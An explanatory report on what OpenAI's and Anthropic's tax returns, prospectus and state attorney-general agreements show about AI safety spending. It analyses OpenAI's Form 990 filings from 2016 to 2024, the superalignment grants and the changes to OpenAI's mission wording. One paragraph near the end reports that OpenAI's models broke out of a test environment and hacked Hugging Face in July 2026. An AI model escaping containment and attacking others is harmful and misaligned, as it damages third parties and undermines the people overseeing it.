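# What nonprofit and public benefit corporation filings reveal about AI developers' safety spending

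## What must AI developers file, and what would count as a safety figure?

Organisations in the United States have to file documents with the tax authorities, with state officials and, if they sell shares to the public, with the federal securities regulator. Many of these documents are public. Two leading AI developers, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have each made a legal commitment to benefit humanity, and both present the safety of their systems as part of keeping it. A reader who wants to know how much they devote to safety might reasonably start with these filings.

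Safety spending means the money, staff time and computing power a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe. Whether a filing could show any of it depends first on the developer's legal structure, because that determines which documents exist.

### Three legal forms

A tax-exempt nonprofit has no owners. It may run a surplus and own businesses, but it must use what it earns for its stated purpose and cannot pay profits to investors. In return, the federal government generally does not tax the income from its charitable work. An ordinary corporation belongs to its stockholders, pays tax on its profits, and has directors who run it for the stockholders' financial benefit.

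A public benefit corporation (PBC) resembles an ordinary corporation in most respects: it pays tax, raises money from investors and can pay them dividends. But its charter names a public benefit, which its directors must weigh against the stockholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, also requires it to weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. PBC status does not bring a tax exemption, so it does not bring the public reporting that comes with one.

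OpenAI now combines two of these forms. It began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax returns, shows that from 2019 a growing part of senior staff's pay came from related organisations, which control the nonprofit, are controlled by it, or share control with it. The nonprofit changed its name to OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Since a restructuring that month, OpenAI Group PBC has run the business under the Foundation's control. The New York Times reported on the first return to cover the new structure on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) gives the value of the Foundation's stake in the company at the end of 2025.

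Anthropic has never had a nonprofit parent. It was founded in 2021 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026), and its certificate of incorporation from that year names a public benefit. On 1 June 2026, it submitted a confidential draft of the registration statement that a company needs before it can sell shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026). It filed a public version on 26 October and an amended version on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI had no plans to go public before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News (*Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, 2026), so investors have no comparable document for it.

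### The documents

These legal forms produce six main kinds of document. In the table, SEC stands for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal securities regulator.

| Document | Who files it | How often | Who may read it | Does anyone independent check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990 | Most larger tax-exempt organisations, among them the OpenAI Foundation | Every year | Anyone | Not as a rule; the filer states whether an accountant compiled, reviewed or audited its accounts |
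| State charity filings | Charities, in states that require them; OpenAI listed California and Delaware as due a copy of its 2024 return | Usually every year | Depends on the state, though the Form 990 is public in any case | A copy of the return adds no check of its own |
| Certificate of incorporation (the charter) | Every corporation, nonprofit or for-profit, in its home state | At founding and at each amendment | Anyone who obtains a copy from the state | No; it is a legal text without accounts |
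| Benefit statement | A Delaware PBC, which owes it to its stockholders | At least every two years | Stockholders; publication is optional | Only if the company chooses or its charter demands it |
| Prospectus, inside Form S-1 | A company about to sell shares to the public | Once per offering, with amendments | Anyone, after the public filing | An auditor examines the yearly financial statements; the SEC does not vouch for the document |
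| Annual report, Form 10-K | A company with publicly traded shares | Every year | Anyone | An auditor examines the financial statements |

Of the two developers, only OpenAI files a Form 990. According to ProPublica, an exempt organisation must file the full form unless it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets, in which case it can file a shorter version. Anthropic's corporate tax returns are confidential. When a reader asked for an Anthropic counterpart to OpenAI's yearly filings, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) replied that a PBC does not have to make such filings to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The closest substitute he had was a set of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation, which Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware.

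Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders could read a yearly account of OpenAI's nonprofit but nothing similar for Anthropic. Anthropic's listing partly reversed this. Anthropic must now publish an annual report with audited accounts, the first due in 2027, while OpenAI's operating company has no such obligation as long as its shares are privately held.

Form 990 also appears long after the year it covers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, and the return for 2025 reached the press in December 2026. Each date was more than ten months after the end of the year covered.

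### Inside Form 990

Most of the form concerns governance, pay and compliance with tax rules. Five parts of it matter for safety spending.

In Part III, the filer describes its program services, the activities through which it pursues its charitable purpose. It must describe the three largest by expense and report each one's total expense, the portion spent on grants, and any revenue. The filer decides how to divide its work into program services. A nonprofit could list AI safety research as a separate entry with its own dollar figure, but the form doesn't require this, and OpenAI put all its work for 2024 into a single entry.

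Part IX is a grid whose rows are types of expense, such as grants, officers' pay, other salaries, legal fees, information technology and travel. Its columns split each expense among program services (the charitable work), management and general costs, and fundraising. The salary of a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities goes in the same cell as the salary of a colleague who makes the models more capable. Computing power has no row of its own. A filer that rented it would probably report the bill under information technology or on line 24, where filers write their own labels for expenses that fit nowhere else. A filer could also choose to list "safety research" and an amount on line 24.

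Computing power donated to a nonprofit is even harder to see. Schedule D, an attachment to the form, reconciles a filer's audited accounts with its return. It lists donated services and use of facilities among the expenses that may appear in the accounts but not in Part IX. If a related company let the nonprofit run safety experiments on its machines for free, Part IX could show no cost.

Schedule I lists grants within the United States. For every organisation that received more than $5,000, the filer gives the name, address, tax number and amount, and briefly describes the purpose in its own words. This is the most useful part of the filing for an outsider because each line names another party who knows whether the money arrived and what it paid for. However, the schedule covers only money that leaves the filer, so it omits what a developer spends on its own safety staff.

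Schedule R lists related organisations, with columns for each one's main activity, home state or country, and controlling entity. For partnerships and corporations, it also includes the filer's share of income and year-end assets. Another part covers nineteen types of transaction between the filer and these organisations. The schedule has no column for what a related organisation spends, on safety or anything else. This is probably the form's most important omission for a nonprofit whose subsidiaries build the AI systems.

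Schedule O is a space for written explanations. Some are required, such as how the board reviewed the return, and the filer may add others. A filer could also report a safety figure there, but the figure would have no standard definition.

So none of the five parts has a line for safety. Schedule A includes the word only in describing a class of public charity, organisations that exist to "test for public safety", and not as an expense. The form can be very specific about activities that have consequences under tax law, and has questions about lobbying, hospitals and payments for indoor tanning. The closest equivalent to a safety line is in Schedule D, where a charity that holds conservation easements, which are legal restrictions on how an owner may use a property, must report the hours that staff and volunteers spent monitoring and enforcing them, and the expense of doing so. The format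 of Form 990 could accommodate the same figures for AI safety, but no rule has required them.

### What safety spending can mean

Even if a rule required a safety figure, the filer would have to decide what to count, and at least four kinds of work could qualify. Alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Testing looks for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour before and after a model's release. Misuse safeguards are the filters and monitoring that keep customers from using a model for harm, such as writing malicious software. Security protects the model from theft. A company could reasonably include all four, though a critic could also reasonably argue that only alignment research should count.

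A safety figure depends as much on its unit as on its scope, so the same company can have several correct safety percentages. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion in a year: $7 billion on computing power, $2 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else. It employs 4,000 people at similar pay, and 200 of them do alignment research, using 1% of the computing power. Its safety share is then 5% by headcount and 1% by computing power. The researchers cost $100 million and their computing $70 million, which together make up 1.7% of all spending. If the company also counts the $80 million it spends on testing, $350 million on running misuse filters on customers' requests and $200 million on security, the total rises to $800 million, or 8% of spending.

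Some work can't be sorted this way. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions faithfully makes it both safer and a better product. A security team protects the model from thieves who would misuse it and from rivals who would only copy it. An accountant can assign the whole cost to safety, or half, or only the extra amount that a company indifferent to safety would not have spent. The last figure is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done.

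Even dividing one person's time between organisations takes judgement. OpenAI's 2024 return lists its treasurer as working ten hours a week for the nonprofit and thirty for related organisations, which puts a quarter of his time with the nonprofit. Yet the nonprofit paid $12,933 of his $179,417 in reportable pay, about 7%. OpenAI explained in Schedule O that it had used "a conservative estimate" of the time involved. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, but they differ by a factor of more than three, and a safety total for a large developer would rest on thousands of such allocations.

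### Four questions for any filing

A figure is verifiable if it has a stated definition and an outsider can trace it to records that someone independent of the company has examined. Four questions help judge how close a filing comes to meeting this standard.

1. Whose spending does it cover? A nonprofit's Form 990 reports the nonprofit's own expenses. If a subsidiary employs the safety researchers and pays for the computers, their cost falls outside the return, however carefully the nonprofit fills it in.

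2. Does it separate safety? A total for research and development does not, and neither does a description of safety work without an amount. Where there is an amount, the reader also needs to know which activities went into it and whether the unit is money, staff time or computing power.

3. Who can read it? A benefit statement may go to stockholders alone. Form 990 is public, but the financial statements behind it need not be: OpenAI stated in its 2024 return that it made no documents available to the public "except as required by law". An outsider can then read the totals without being able to trace them any further.

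4. Who has checked it? An officer signs Form 990 under penalty of perjury, which discourages false statements but is no substitute for assurance, an independent accountant's examination of a reported figure. A financial audit is the strictest common form of assurance. A review is much lighter, and in a compilation the accountant only arranges the client's numbers and gives no assurance at all. Form 990 puts reviews and compilations under a single yes-or-no question, to which OpenAI answered yes for 2024; it answered no to the separate question about an audit. A prospectus does contain audited accounts, but the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and does not extend to every number elsewhere in the document. Nor does the regulator fill the gap: the cover page of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy"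 of the prospectus.

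## What do OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024 show about safety?

From 2016 to 2018, OpenAI's nonprofit employed the researchers and paid for the computers, so its returns include the cost of any safety work they did. In 2019, a for-profit subsidiary took over most of the research. By 2024, the nonprofit had one employee and spent almost all its money on grants.

The table below shows the nonprofit's expenses from all nine returns. The totals and pay figures come from ProPublica. Pay means officers' pay plus other salaries, without benefits or payroll taxes. The 2018 computing figure comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the tax authorities' data for that year's return. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 gives the grants for 2021 and 2022, and the return for 2024 gives those for 2023 and 2024.

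| Year | Total expenses | Pay | All other expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $11.24 million | $6.65 million | $4.58 million |
| 2017 | $28.67 million | $14.64 million | $14.03 million |
| 2018 | $51.55 million | $13.19 million | $38.36 million, including $30.57 million for cloud computing |
| 2019 | $3.33 million | –$0.99 million | $4.33 million |
| 2020 | $12.99 million | $0.61 million | $12.38 million |
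| 2021 | $1.39 million | $0.27 million | $1.12 million, including $0.08 million in grants |
| 2022 | $1.29 million | $0.10 million | $1.20 million, including $0.36 million in grants |
| 2023 | $2.87 million | None reported | $2.87 million, including $2.64 million in grants |
| 2024 | $7.78 million | $0.01 million | $7.76 million, including $7.61 million in grants |

### When the nonprofit did the research

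The 2018 return is the last to cover a full year of research inside the nonprofit. Cloud computing cost $30,574,302 that year, or 59% of all expenses. OpenAI listed it on line 24 under its own label, "Cloud Computing Expenses", and reported only $231,825 on the form's standard line for information technology. Pay, here including benefits and payroll taxes, came to $15,406,921 for the 113 people the nonprofit employed during the year.

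Pay was slightly higher in 2017, at $15,775,142, than in 2018, so computing and other non-pay costs account for all of the growth in spending between the two years. By 2018 the nonprofit was spending about twice as much on cloud computing as on staff, so a safety share measured by headcount would have left out most of the budget.

The return doesn't list safety spending separately. OpenAI described all its work in one program entry of $45,962,818, which equals its total program service expenses for the year. The entry covers the publication of OpenAI's Charter, a robot hand that manipulated objects, a system that beat strong players at the video game Dota 2, two training programs and testimony to Congress. The word "safety" does not appear in the description, although OpenAI's mission statement in the same return refers to helping the world build "safe AI technology".

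The salary listings don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety either. Form 990 lists the pay of officers and the best-paid staff, which in 2018 included $384,167 for Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director. Staff have titles such as "senior researcher" and "technical staff", with no reference to safety in any of the nine years. A reader who already knew what each person worked on could add up the salaries of those working on safety, but only for the handful of people listed.

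The method OpenAI used to divide costs in its 2018 return could also have produced a safety figure. OpenAI assigned 78.4% of each of several costs, including salaries, rent, benefits, payroll taxes and travel, to program services and the other 21.6% to administration. A uniform rate like this usually comes from a count of staff or their hours, which could also have divided research staff between safety and other work. If OpenAI had stated that 10 of its 113 employees worked on safety, for example, a reader could have estimated their pay at very roughly $1.4 million. Computing would have been harder to divide, because OpenAI assigned the whole cloud bill to program services, and splitting it further would have required records of which experiments used the machines.

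The 2018 accounts also had stronger backing than later ones. An independent accountant had audited them, according to the data that Siviq reproduces. Siviq's own summary of the return gets this wrong, but the underlying fields are clear. The audited expenses match the return to the dollar. The revenue figures differ by $20 million because, according to OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018, a donor pledged the money in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI also stated there that its documents were "available upon request". An outsider could therefore see OpenAI's total spending for 2018 and, as a separate item, its computing bill, both backed by audited accounts, but not how much it spent on safety.

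### What left the returns in 2019

Ebrahim's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* recounts that OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the money its models would require, and that Microsoft initially invested $1 billion in it. That same year, the nonprofit's reported expenses fell by 94%, from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, because OpenAI had moved its research to another legal entity and the tax return covered only the nonprofit.

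The pay listings show the move taking place. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's leaders, each received $175,000 from the nonprofit in 2018. In 2019 each received $29,167 from it, equal to two months' pay at the old rate, as well as a sum from related organisations. They probably changed payrolls around the start of March. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2020), the return for 2019, was signed on 16 November 2020, so the public accounts did not show the change until about twenty months after it happened.

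Even the pay that stayed with the nonprofit became hard to interpret. For 2019, OpenAI reported other salaries and wages of minus $1,264,221, so the line must include a credit larger than the amount the nonprofit paid out. The credit most likely came from the for-profit subsidiary, a partnership that had to reimburse the nonprofit for certain research expenses, according to the California copy of OpenAI's 2020 return. If the nonprofit subtracted these reimbursements from its salary costs, the salary line no longer showed how much it spent on staff.

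The 2020 figures fit this explanation. Five technical and policy staff received $790,603 from the nonprofit that year, more than twice the $363,861 it reported for all salaries other than officers' pay. For 2023, ProPublica lists $50,000 in pay from the nonprofit to its treasurer but shows no pay among the nonprofit's expenses. This isn't necessarily improper, since the nonprofit bears no net cost if someone else repays it. But it means that readers can't use the pay lines from 2019 onwards to estimate staff time on safety or anything else.

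OpenAI's returns continued to describe the work after its costs no longer appeared in them. In the program description of its 2020 return, reproduced on Impala's *OpenAI Inc* page, OpenAI credited the nonprofit, "through its control" of the for-profit, with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and Jukebox, a system that generates music. The description also lists Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several AI models respond to. Many researchers would count Microscope as safety work because it helps people understand how a model reaches its outputs, but the return doesn't give its cost.

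### The 2024 return

The same pattern is much stronger in the 2024 return. OpenAI reported revenue of $691,271, nearly all of it from investments, and expenses of $7,775,308, of which $7,610,333 (98%) was grants. The nonprofit employed one person during the year.

Its single program entry has an expense figure of $7,672,066. Beside this figure is a long description, most of which concerns the for-profit companies. It lists five achievements for the year:

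1. OpenAI gave experts in misinformation, hateful content and bias early access to Sora, its video model, so that they could test it.
2. The nonprofit formed a Safety and Security Committee, which made recommendations on governance, security and transparency.
3. OpenAI made a model called o1-mini available for free.
4. It began a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory to study how scientists could use AI safely in the laboratory.
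5. It introduced deliberative alignment, a training method that teaches models the text of written safety rules, and published two papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

Most of the list has something to do with safety, but the $7.7 million is not what that work cost. The expense grid shows that all but $61,733 of program service expenses went to grants. The rest was $45,000 of depreciation and amortisation, $12,933 in pay for the treasurer and $3,800 in office expenses, and the row for information technology is empty. The nonprofit's own money did not pay for the people who developed deliberative alignment or the computers they used.

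The nonprofit formed the Safety and Security Committee and drew its chair, Zico Kolter, from its own board. Kolter worked an average of five hours a week as a director and received $53,494 in 2024, all of it from related organisations. So even a safety body inside the nonprofit has no visible cost among the nonprofit's expenses.

OpenAI's figures for 2024 are also harder to check than those for 2018. OpenAI reported on its 2024 return that the nonprofit's own accounts were not audited, and that the nonprofit was not included in audited consolidated statements, which combine a parent's accounts with those of the companies it controls. The for-profit companies may well have had their own audits. But according to the return, no audited accounts linked the nonprofit's figures to theirs, so a reader cannot reconcile the two.

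The nonprofit's 2024 return covers a very small part of OpenAI's activity. There is no official total to compare it with, because OpenAI's companies were privately held and published no consolidated accounts for that year. One rough guide is the $6.6 billion that investors provided late in 2024, according to Ebrahim, which is about 850 times the nonprofit's expenses for the whole year. Money raised in one year may pay for several, so this ratio does not compare spending. The nonprofit's past spending supports the same conclusion. In 2018, when models were far smaller, it spent almost four times as much on cloud computing alone as it spent on everything in 2024.

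### Where the 2024 grants went

The grants are the only part of the return that directly shows safety spending. Schedule I lists 22 of them. OpenAI described the purpose of each in a few words, and the table classifies them by those descriptions. "Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for research on keeping AI systems under control once they become more capable than people. It was also the name of an internal team to which the company had pledged 20% of its computing power, but Schedule I does not cover that pledge.

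| Recipient | Amount | Purpose as stated | AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Stanford University | $524,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Harvard University | $518,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Princeton University | $420,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
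| EleutherAI | $250,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Toyota Technological Institute | $230,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Cornell University | $150,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
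| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| University of Michigan (second grant) | $102,000 | Superalignment Research Grant | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | Research to ensure AI Safety | Yes |
| Meridian Prime | $1,000,000 | AI Safety Fund | Probably |
| Operation Hope | $500,000 | Research AI Economic Opportunity | No |
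| Turnio PBC | $500,000 | LLMs for Education/Health/Economics | No |
| Benefits Data Trust | $100,000 | OpenAI Economic Opportunity Prize | No |
| Digital Green Foundation | $100,000 | AI Small Scale Farming | No |
| Khan Academy | $100,000 | Khanmigo for School Districts | No |
| Recidiviz | $50,000 | OpenAI Foundation Day Grant | No subject stated |

The fourteen Superalignment grants total $4,927,000. Adding the grant to the Center for AI Safety brings the total for clearly stated safety purposes to $5,260,333, or 69% of all grants. Including Meridian Prime's $1 million would raise the total to $6,260,333, or 82%. The 22 grant amounts sum to the grant total in the expense grid, so the classification leaves out no grant money.

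The name "AI Safety Fund" suggests that Meridian Prime would pass its grant on to others, whom the schedule doesn't identify. The grant can reasonably be included in the total OpenAI gave towards safety, but counting it as safety research that someone carried out would require evidence of how the final recipients used the money. The Recidiviz grant could in theory be for anything, but counting it would add less than one percentage point.

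There is also some doubt about the larger group, because all fourteen Superalignment grants list the same three-word purpose, with no project title or researcher's name. Counting only work on controlling very capable systems would require finding out what each university did with the money, and part of a university grant often goes to overheads. OpenAI's oversight of the grants is also hard to judge. It stated that it "may require" a written agreement or periodic reports, depending on the recipient and the size of the grant, but did not say which grants had these requirements.

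Still, this is the closest that any of OpenAI's returns comes to a verifiable figure for safety spending, because the recipients could confirm the amounts. UC Berkeley, Michigan, Texas and Virginia, which together received $1,602,000, are public universities, so outsiders may be able to request the grant papers under state public-records laws. The figure comes without OpenAI's own definition of AI safety or an audit of the accounts that the amounts came from.

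The $6,260,333 figure is also easy to misuse, because the return has no information on the safety staff and computing power inside the for-profit companies. The figure is 81% of the nonprofit's expenses and about 0.1% of the $6.6 billion that investors put in, but neither percentage describes OpenAI's safety effort.

### Why the subsidiaries' costs do not appear

Schedule R for 2024 lists thirteen entities that the nonprofit controls. OpenAI gave "Research and Technology" as the primary activity of all thirteen, so the schedule doesn't show which ones employed researchers. The entities fall into three classes under federal tax law, and how much of an entity's spending belongs on the nonprofit's return depends on its class.

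OpenAI GP LLC is a disregarded entity, which is a company with one owner that tax law treats as part of that owner. The owner has to include the entity's income and expenses in its own return, so any costs of OpenAI GP LLC should already be in the nonprofit's $7.8 million. The columns for the LLC's income and assets are blank. Its role was to control other companies, and a company like this can direct a very large business while spending little or nothing itself.

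Three more entities, OpenAI Global LLC, OpenAI Holdings LLC and Aestas LLC, counted as partnerships. A partnership does not normally pay income tax. Each year it allocates its income and losses among its partners and reports each partner's share on a Schedule K-1. A nonprofit that is a partner generally accounts for its share on its own return. Part of the cost of OpenAI's research could have entered the 2024 figures only in this way, but OpenAI stated that the nonprofit "was not allocated any income or loss in 2024".

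OpenAI's capped-profit structure at the time explains this. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a fixed limit, and everything above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also had a small investment interest in return for the assets it had originally contributed, so there might be little or nothing to allocate to it until profits passed the caps. If the partnerships had spent $5 billion in a year and allocated just 1% of that to the nonprofit, its return would have included another $50 million in costs, more than six times the expenses it actually reported, though still without a line for safety.

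The other nine entities were corporations, including OpenAI LLC and subsidiaries in Ireland, Britain, France, Japan and Singapore. A corporation is taxed separately from its owners and reports its own costs. An owner reports any dividends as income but does not report a share of the corporation's expenses, even if it has complete control of the company.

So the rules required the nonprofit to report all of the disregarded entity's costs, none of the corporations' costs, and whatever share of costs the partnerships allocated to it, which OpenAI says was zero. Outsiders can't check that zero because the Schedule K-1 statements are not public, but the returns can be explained without assuming that OpenAI left out anything it should have included.

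OpenAI deliberately kept its for-profit subsidiaries' activities separate from the nonprofit. In Schedule O, it listed the steps it had taken to protect its tax exemption, including a structure in which those activities "would not flow through to the Organization". A charity that runs a large commercial business directly may owe tax on the income and may put its exempt status at risk. Keeping the business separate protects the charity, but as a side effect it keeps the cost of safety research out of the only yearly return the public can read.

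OpenAI ticked yes for three of the nineteen types of transaction in Schedule R: related organisations had performed services for the nonprofit, shared facilities or other assets with it, and reimbursed some of its expenses. It left the space for amounts blank. Filers have to give amounts only for certain relationships and above certain thresholds, so this may also be within the rules. But readers cannot tell from the form whether the shared assets included computing power.

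The program entry on Form 990 describes the work of the whole group because OpenAI was allowed to include what it achieved through companies it controlled. The expense figure beside that description had to follow tax law, so it covers only a small part of the group.

### The word "safely"

The 2024 return drew more attention for its mission statement than for its numbers. Each Form 990 filer must briefly describe its mission, and Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for all nine years in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He notes that these descriptions have legal weight because the Internal Revenue Service can use them to judge whether an organisation should keep its tax exemption.

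The references to safety changed several times:

| Returns | What the mission statement included about safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | A wish to help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2021 | A goal to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same goal, and a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Nothing; the mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

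The mission statement in the return for 2024 also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there from the start. The new wording probably dates from 2025. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024), the return for 2023, still had the old statement when Altman signed it on 13 November 2024. He signed the return for 2024 a year later, under the nonprofit's new name, three weeks after the October 2025 restructuring.

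Willison's collection shows that the word "safely" first appeared in OpenAI's mission statement in the return for 2022. Earlier returns used "safe", so the return for 2024 was the first without any reference to safety in the mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) incorrectly states that every filing before the 2024 return contained "safely". The title also gives the number of changes as six, but the article lists six versions, which means five changes.

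Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, brought the deletion to wider notice in an article that Claims Journal (2026) republished on 17 February. He considers the change significant and sees the new wording as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safe products. He acknowledges that OpenAI still mentions safety when discussing its mission on its website. But he argues that if neither the nonprofit nor the company has safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it, particularly as all but one of the directors sat on both boards.

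OpenAI has explained the shorter wording, though apparently not in answer to Ebrahim. Gioino quotes a passage that she links to the announcement of the restructuring, months before Ebrahim's article. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe artificial general intelligence and share the benefits. "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal", it added. On this account, safety had become a means to the mission and no longer needed to be in the mission statement.

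The return gives some support to both sides. OpenAI removed the phrase "safely benefits humanity" from the mission statement, but the program description still refers to the importance of building AI that "safely benefits humanity." Anyone who wanted to renounce safety would probably have removed the phrase there too. But someone may also have updated the mission statement carefully and reused old text for the description.

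The wording of OpenAI's mission statement is very weak evidence of its safety spending. OpenAI added "safely" to the statement in the return for 2022, when the nonprofit's grants for all purposes totaled $363,333. The word was still there in the return for 2023, when grants totaled $2,641,712. OpenAI dropped the word from the return for 2024, even though the nonprofit gave at least $5,260,333 for AI safety alone that year, more than its total grants in either of the previous two years. The returns give no safety spending figures in any of these years for the for-profit companies, where the safety researchers worked.

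This doesn't answer Ebrahim's point about accountability, which doesn't depend on amounts. Regulators and courts can judge a nonprofit's directors against its mission, and a promise to benefit humanity is harder to enforce than a promise to do so safely. Ebrahim also notes that California's attorney general obtained separate safety conditions as part of the restructuring, including a committee that can halt a product's release. Those conditions bind OpenAI regardless of the mission stated on its tax return, but they concern who makes safety decisions and don't require the nonprofit to report what safety costs.

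## What has OpenAI had to disclose since its 2025 restructuring?

OpenAI's restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, gave two state attorneys general new rights to information about the company. It gave the public one new document, an annual report on the company's progress toward its mission. None of the new duties requires OpenAI to state how much money, staff time or computing power it spends on safety.

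### Who reports what under the new structure

The restructuring turned OpenAI's main for-profit company into OpenAI Group PBC and replaced investors' profit-capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares later.

The Foundation's control of the company comes from a special class of share, Class N, and does not depend on the size of this stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, such as changing its public benefit or selling material assets, but not for setting a safety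 budget. Gioino wrote that the nonprofit had given up 74% of its control, but that figure is the share of the company's stock that others own.

Partnerships used to hold OpenAI's main business, but OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation. The Foundation's Form 990 should therefore show the value of its shares in the company, but not the company's spending.

The company's own tax return and benefit statement don't fill this gap, because the public has no right to see either. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, that OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering. The public cannot read the draft filing, which is written for investors, until the company files openly.

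### The agreements with Delaware and California

State attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds its assets in California, so both states reviewed the restructuring. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's review took more than a year. Each state agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 commitments and matches the two states' documents paragraph by paragraph. The documents are nearly the same, so the table follows the California text.

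| Duty to report or notify | Who receives the information | Must the public be able to see it? | Does it concern resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the OpenAI Charter, the principles the company uses to carry out its mission | Everyone | Yes | No |
| Publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates the company's progress toward its mission | Everyone | Yes | Only if OpenAI chooses |
| Hand over the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, and any material amendment | Attorney general | No | No |
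| Give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | Attorney general | No | No |
| Share with the committee's chair everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything more they receive on safety and security | The chair | No | It could include budgets |
| Make members of a Foundation board committee available twice a year and senior company staff every quarter, with timely information on operations and progress | Attorney general | No | Only if the attorney general asks |
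| Give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Attorney general | No | No |

The annual report is the obvious place to publish a figure for safety spending, but the agreement requires it only to cover progress toward the mission and does not require anyone independent to check it. In early September 2026, about seven weeks before the first anniversary of the restructuring, the Not For Private Gain coalition found that OpenAI had not yet published a report. The coalition proposed eight topics for the first one, including the funding, staff and technology that the Safety and Security Committee receives. On that topic, it asked OpenAI to give "some specific numbers" so that readers could follow them over time.

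The regular meetings could produce more information than the annual report. California's attorney general could ask senior staff every quarter how many people work on safety and how much computing power they have. But the public would not hear the answer, and OpenAI might not give one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office complained that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about such incidents. This is one side's account in a lawsuit, and the questions were about attacks rather than spending. Still, it suggests that a right to meet managers is a weak substitute for requiring OpenAI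 to report safety figures.

The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that need 21 days' notice. A review of safety spending would not qualify. The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and OpenAI, so a member of the public probably could not sue to obtain the annual report. Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

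Another commitment might affect safety budgets without requiring anyone to report them. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Moving computing power from a safety team to a product team might well count as a safety issue. But as Not For Private Gain points out, OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security issues", so outsiders can't tell whether the rule covers such decisions.

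### The cost of the Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee, which remains part of the nonprofit, can require changes to a model or stop its release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. In May 2026 he testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had formally requested two model delays and that its requests for more information had caused others.

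The committee's work takes directors' time, and doing it well would also take staff, outside experts and access to models and computers. The Foundation's accounts may show almost none of these costs. In 2024, related organisations paid Kolter and the seven other directors who were not OpenAI executives a total of $971,226, according to ProPublica. Those fees covered all their board work, so they don't show how much the committee cost.

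Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has its own staff to support oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were for grantmaking and general operations. Company employees may be helping the committee without any announcement. Under the agreement with California, the company must give the Foundation the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

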